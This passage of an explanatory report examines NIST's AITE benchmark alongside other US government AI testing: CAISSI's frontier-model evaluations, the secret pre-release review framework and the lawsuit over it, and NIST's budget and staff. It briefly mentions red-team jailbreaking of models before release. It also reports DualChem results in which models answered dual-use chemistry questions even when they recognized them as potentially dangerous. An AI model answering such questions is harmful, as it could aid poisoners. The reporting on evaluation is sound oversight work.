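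Hidden data make the first claim more credible because they rule out leaked test data as the explanation for a good score. They do little to support the other two. For example, the classifier from Zwolak's group was much less accurate on real patches than on simulated ones like those in its training data, even though no test data had leaked.

In its FAQs, NIST warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. It hopes that some generalization "might be possible in some circumstances" once AITE has many datasets. How much a larger collection would help depends on whether a user wants to know a model's average performance or its performance on one new task.

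Suppose AITE used a common scale from 0 to 100, and a model's true scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. An average over three tests would estimate the model's average over all such tasks to within about 17 points. With 200 tests, the margin would shrink to about 2 points. But a prediction for one new task would still have a margin of about 29 points, because that task could be one of the model's best or worst. Adding more images to each test would not reduce that margin.

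A large collection of related tests could allow better predictions. If NIST had results from many models on ten tests of medical images, it could hide the results of one test and try to predict them from the other nine. If the predictions were accurate for each of the ten in turn, a hospital would have some reason to trust a prediction about its own scans; otherwise, it would know that it needed its own test. NIST cannot do this with three unrelated tests and one model.

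NIST would also need comparable scores, since an average of AITE's three current metrics would be meaningless. And if NIST kept favoring tasks that are easy to add, as it plans to in the early phases, even 200 tests would show little about how well a model writes a report or carries out a long experiment.

For a buyer with a particular use in mind, a test on the buyer's own data is better evidence than a general average. NIST makes the same point in its FAQs to attract data providers, calling it "essential" that test data reflect the actual application. Such a test still measures only the model, not its effect on the people who use it. In August 2026, NIST introduced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world impact and outcomes of AI systems. A dispatch center, for example, would want to know whether its staff find more emergencies with the model than without it, and it can learn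 this only by trying the model in its own control room.

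## AITE within US government testing of AI

No federal law, contract rule or agency policy appears to require an AITE score or to reward one with a license or preference in government contracts. A dispatch center, for example, can try a model in its own control room without consulting AITE. Developers enter voluntarily, and NIST states that it "does not approve, recommend, or endorse" any company's product.

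Companies could end up needing AITE scores even without a new law. NIST cannot make companies take its face recognition tests, but some buyers now require the tests in contracts. A federal agency could likewise ask bidders for their results on an AITE test, once there is one relevant to its work.

NIST's AI testing was linked to federal purchasing before AITE, through another part of the agency. The General Services Administration (GSA) handles much of the government's buying and runs USAi, an AI platform for federal employees. GSA and NIST's center for testing frontier models (the most capable ones) agreed to develop clearer and more consistent tests for that platform.

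### The center that tests frontier models

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean the center tests only superhuman systems.

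CAISSI and AITE are both voluntary for developers and both belong to NIST, but they differ in most other ways.

| | AITE | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is tested | Any provider's model that fits the rules | Leading US models, by agreement with their developers, and foreign models |
| For what | Accuracy on three image tasks | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks, and security flaws |
| Who sees the results | Everyone | Developers and national security agencies; the public sees some reports |
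| What follows | A place on a leaderboard | Developers can improve safeguards, and agencies can use the findings in their work |

NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) also measures general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, so its subjects overlap a little with AITE's. But CAISSI prioritizes national security evaluations, and its staff need much closer access to a model than AITE does. According to NIST's March 2026 presentation, CAISSI's agreements can give it a model before release and waive the developer's terms of service. Staff can then try to jailbreak the model, that is, get it to break its own rules.

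The center shares those results with the developer in confidence. It also chairs a task force that includes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and passes findings to agencies that work on national security. Some secrecy is sensible because a full account of how to get weapons advice out of a model would help others do the same, a risk that AITE's results don't carry. Still, the public learns little about the leading American models from these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier company.

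CAISI doesn't need anyone's permission to test Chinese models with open weights, since it can download them. NIST's list of the center's updates includes assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and all the models it names this year are Chinese. NIST could fill AITE's leaderboard the same way, by running open models itself instead of waiting for applications.

The list also indicates that CAISSI has continued to publish some work, although *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says it "has stopped publishing its research". The list includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out on August 14, so the center published at least one assessment after that date. It has also released a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, with comments open until February 2027. The report is more accurate about safety assessments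 of particular models. In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped releasing some of them.

#### Hidden chemistry questions

CAISSI's partners use hidden test data too. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, announced DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center. It has 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that can be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous.

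Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, said the data was held out because models overfit to widely distributed tests, which is also the reason NIST gives for AITE. Scores on AITE and DualChem are not comparable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes on genome images is better at the task, while one that answers more of DualChem's questions correctly could be more useful to a poisoner as well as a chemist.

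DualChem also differs from AITE in who handles the data, because Scale, a private company, ran the models on it. To test closed models, Scale probably had to send the questions to the developers' servers, which protects a test less well than a sequestered environment does.

#### Independence from the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think a closer connection could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center has had no permanent leader since about the summer. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. NIST's head is now acting director. The White House did not answer specific questions about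 the center.

AITE also depends on NIST's independence, although the story is not about AITE. AITE's formulas are public, but someone who suspected that NIST had changed a score could not recompute it without the hidden data and the model's answers.

### A review framework that the public cannot read

The government does its most secretive testing of frontier models largely outside NIST. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Commerce, acting through NIST's director, has only a consulting role.

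The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or permits for new models.

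On August 4, officials previewed the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that open-weight models were exempt, but that officials were considering whether to include them. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

#### The lawsuit

The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the records with four agencies on August 7 and sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records are needed urgently because new models are already going through the review. More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also urged the White House to release the framework, according to Semafor.

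In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy writes that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This claim goes further than the text of the order, which makes participation voluntary for developers, though companies may find the review hard to refuse. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

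The first release, in mid-September, contained 132 pages from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of interest blacked out. He learned little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

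The refusal came with an index of the records, which Bot Mutiny summarizes in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Record | Pages | The government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged government communications |
| A May draft of an executive order on AI security, cited for the legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
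| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The index lists nothing on the terms of GOLD EAGLE. The messages about partners begin on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government seems to have been approving early access before it finished the rules.

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the partners' names, which it says come from confidential customer lists. Hackers could also use a public list to find organizations that held a powerful new model. The case for hiding the whole framework is weaker. The White House previewed it to the companies whose models it covers, so keeping it from everyone else does little to stop those companies from adapting to it. Secrecy might still keep foreign governments from learning what American agencies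 look for. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds as of November 6.

AITE is far more open about its rules, which anyone can read and criticize even though the images are hidden. A cyber benchmark may need more secrecy, because even a description of a task could point to a weakness in real software. That risk would hardly justify secrecy about the legal authority for the review.

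### The September accord and proposed laws

In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety accord. Under self-policing, developers would do much of the testing themselves, on data they already have. In early November the Associated Press wrote that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

A law could make testing compulsory. In July the Congressional Research Service cited the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft that covers security testing of frontier models. Both are older than AITE, so their drafters could not have planned a role for it. The Service also warned that the voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. AITE has the same weakness, but it matters less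 there because a missing score for reading video frames does not leave a dangerous model unexamined.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration asked NIST for work on AI measurement a year before AITE opened. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, recommends more than 90 actions and names NIST in over 25 of them. These include supporting "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models" and publishing guidelines and resources that federal agencies can use to carry out their own evaluations.

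In its March 2026 presentation, NIST matched its existing projects to these items. It put GenAI and ARIA under the science of measurement, along with CAISI's research on attacks that hijack AI agents. It put its draft advice on automated benchmarks under guidance for agencies. The presentation does not mention AITE, which opened four months later, and AITE's road map and FAQs do not mention the plan.

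The connection is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one. AITE comes from the same laboratory as GenAI and ARIA, and it measures models by comparing them on common data. NIST's web page on AI testing also lists AITE's launch next to a CAISI assessment, conducted jointly with the United Kingdom, of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

AITE fits the request for guidance less well, because an agency cannot learn how to run a test from a leaderboard. But AITE could do the testing for the agency. For example, if the Forest Service had unpublished photos of early wildfires, it could give them to NIST as a data provider and get back scores for several models. The plan also calls for NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks, which none of AITE's three tests measures.

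### Staff and money

AITE started while NIST was shrinking. Kevin Stine, who directs the Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board in early 2026 that the agency had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office in 2025. His laboratory, which runs AITE, had 289 people left after losing about 89, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). If it hired nobody in that time, it lost nearly a quarter of its staff.

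Stine said the losses were forcing NIST to concentrate on fewer things. Critical emerging technologies and the administration's priorities would come first, he said, and "we will adequately resource those". AI falls into both categories, which should protect AITE better than most programs. But Stine spoke about half a year before AITE opened, and his assurance also covers much other AI work.

NIST's laboratory budget has held up better than its staffing, at least until now. The figures below are from NIST (2026), in millions of dollars.

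| Fiscal year | Laboratory programs | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | 857.2 | |
| 2026, enacted | 843.9 | |
| 2027, White House request | 729.2 | −13.6% |
| 2027, House proposal | 725.4 | −14.0% |

For fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, the White House requested $707.2 million for the laboratories (NIST, 2026), but Congress gave them much more. For 2027, the House proposed slightly less for the laboratories than the White House did. The account that pays for them would get $1 billion under the House proposal, but much of that can go to outside projects that members of Congress select. Those projects received $405.3 million from the account in 2026.

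The proposed cuts to the rest of the agency are deeper. APS News (2026) calculated that the White House's request would cut NIST's total budget, excluding those outside projects, by $331 million, or 28%. More than half of that cut would fall on programs that help industry, such as manufacturing support.

Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI in 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, and CAISI gets $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. None of these figures shows what NIST spends on AITE.

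Staff losses have slowed another of the laboratory's programs, through which NIST validates encryption products before federal agencies buy them. Until recently, the work depended heavily on staff reading hundreds of pages of documents. A review of 30 recent validations found that they took 348 days on average. The program had cut its backlog from nearly two years to about six months, but its manager, David Hawes, said that this was "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would otherwise be much shorter. Adding a model to AITE should take far less work than validating an encryption product, but each new test still requires staff.

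The three launch tests have six task champions. At that rate, 200 tests would need 400 champions, more than the whole laboratory employs. This comparison is rough, because champions have other duties and could each look after several tests. But NIST can hardly reach hundreds of tests with its own people, and its road map makes growth depend on "capacity and levels of engagement". To reach that scale, NIST would need data providers to do most of the work of building each test, including the labeling, and leave NIST to check it.
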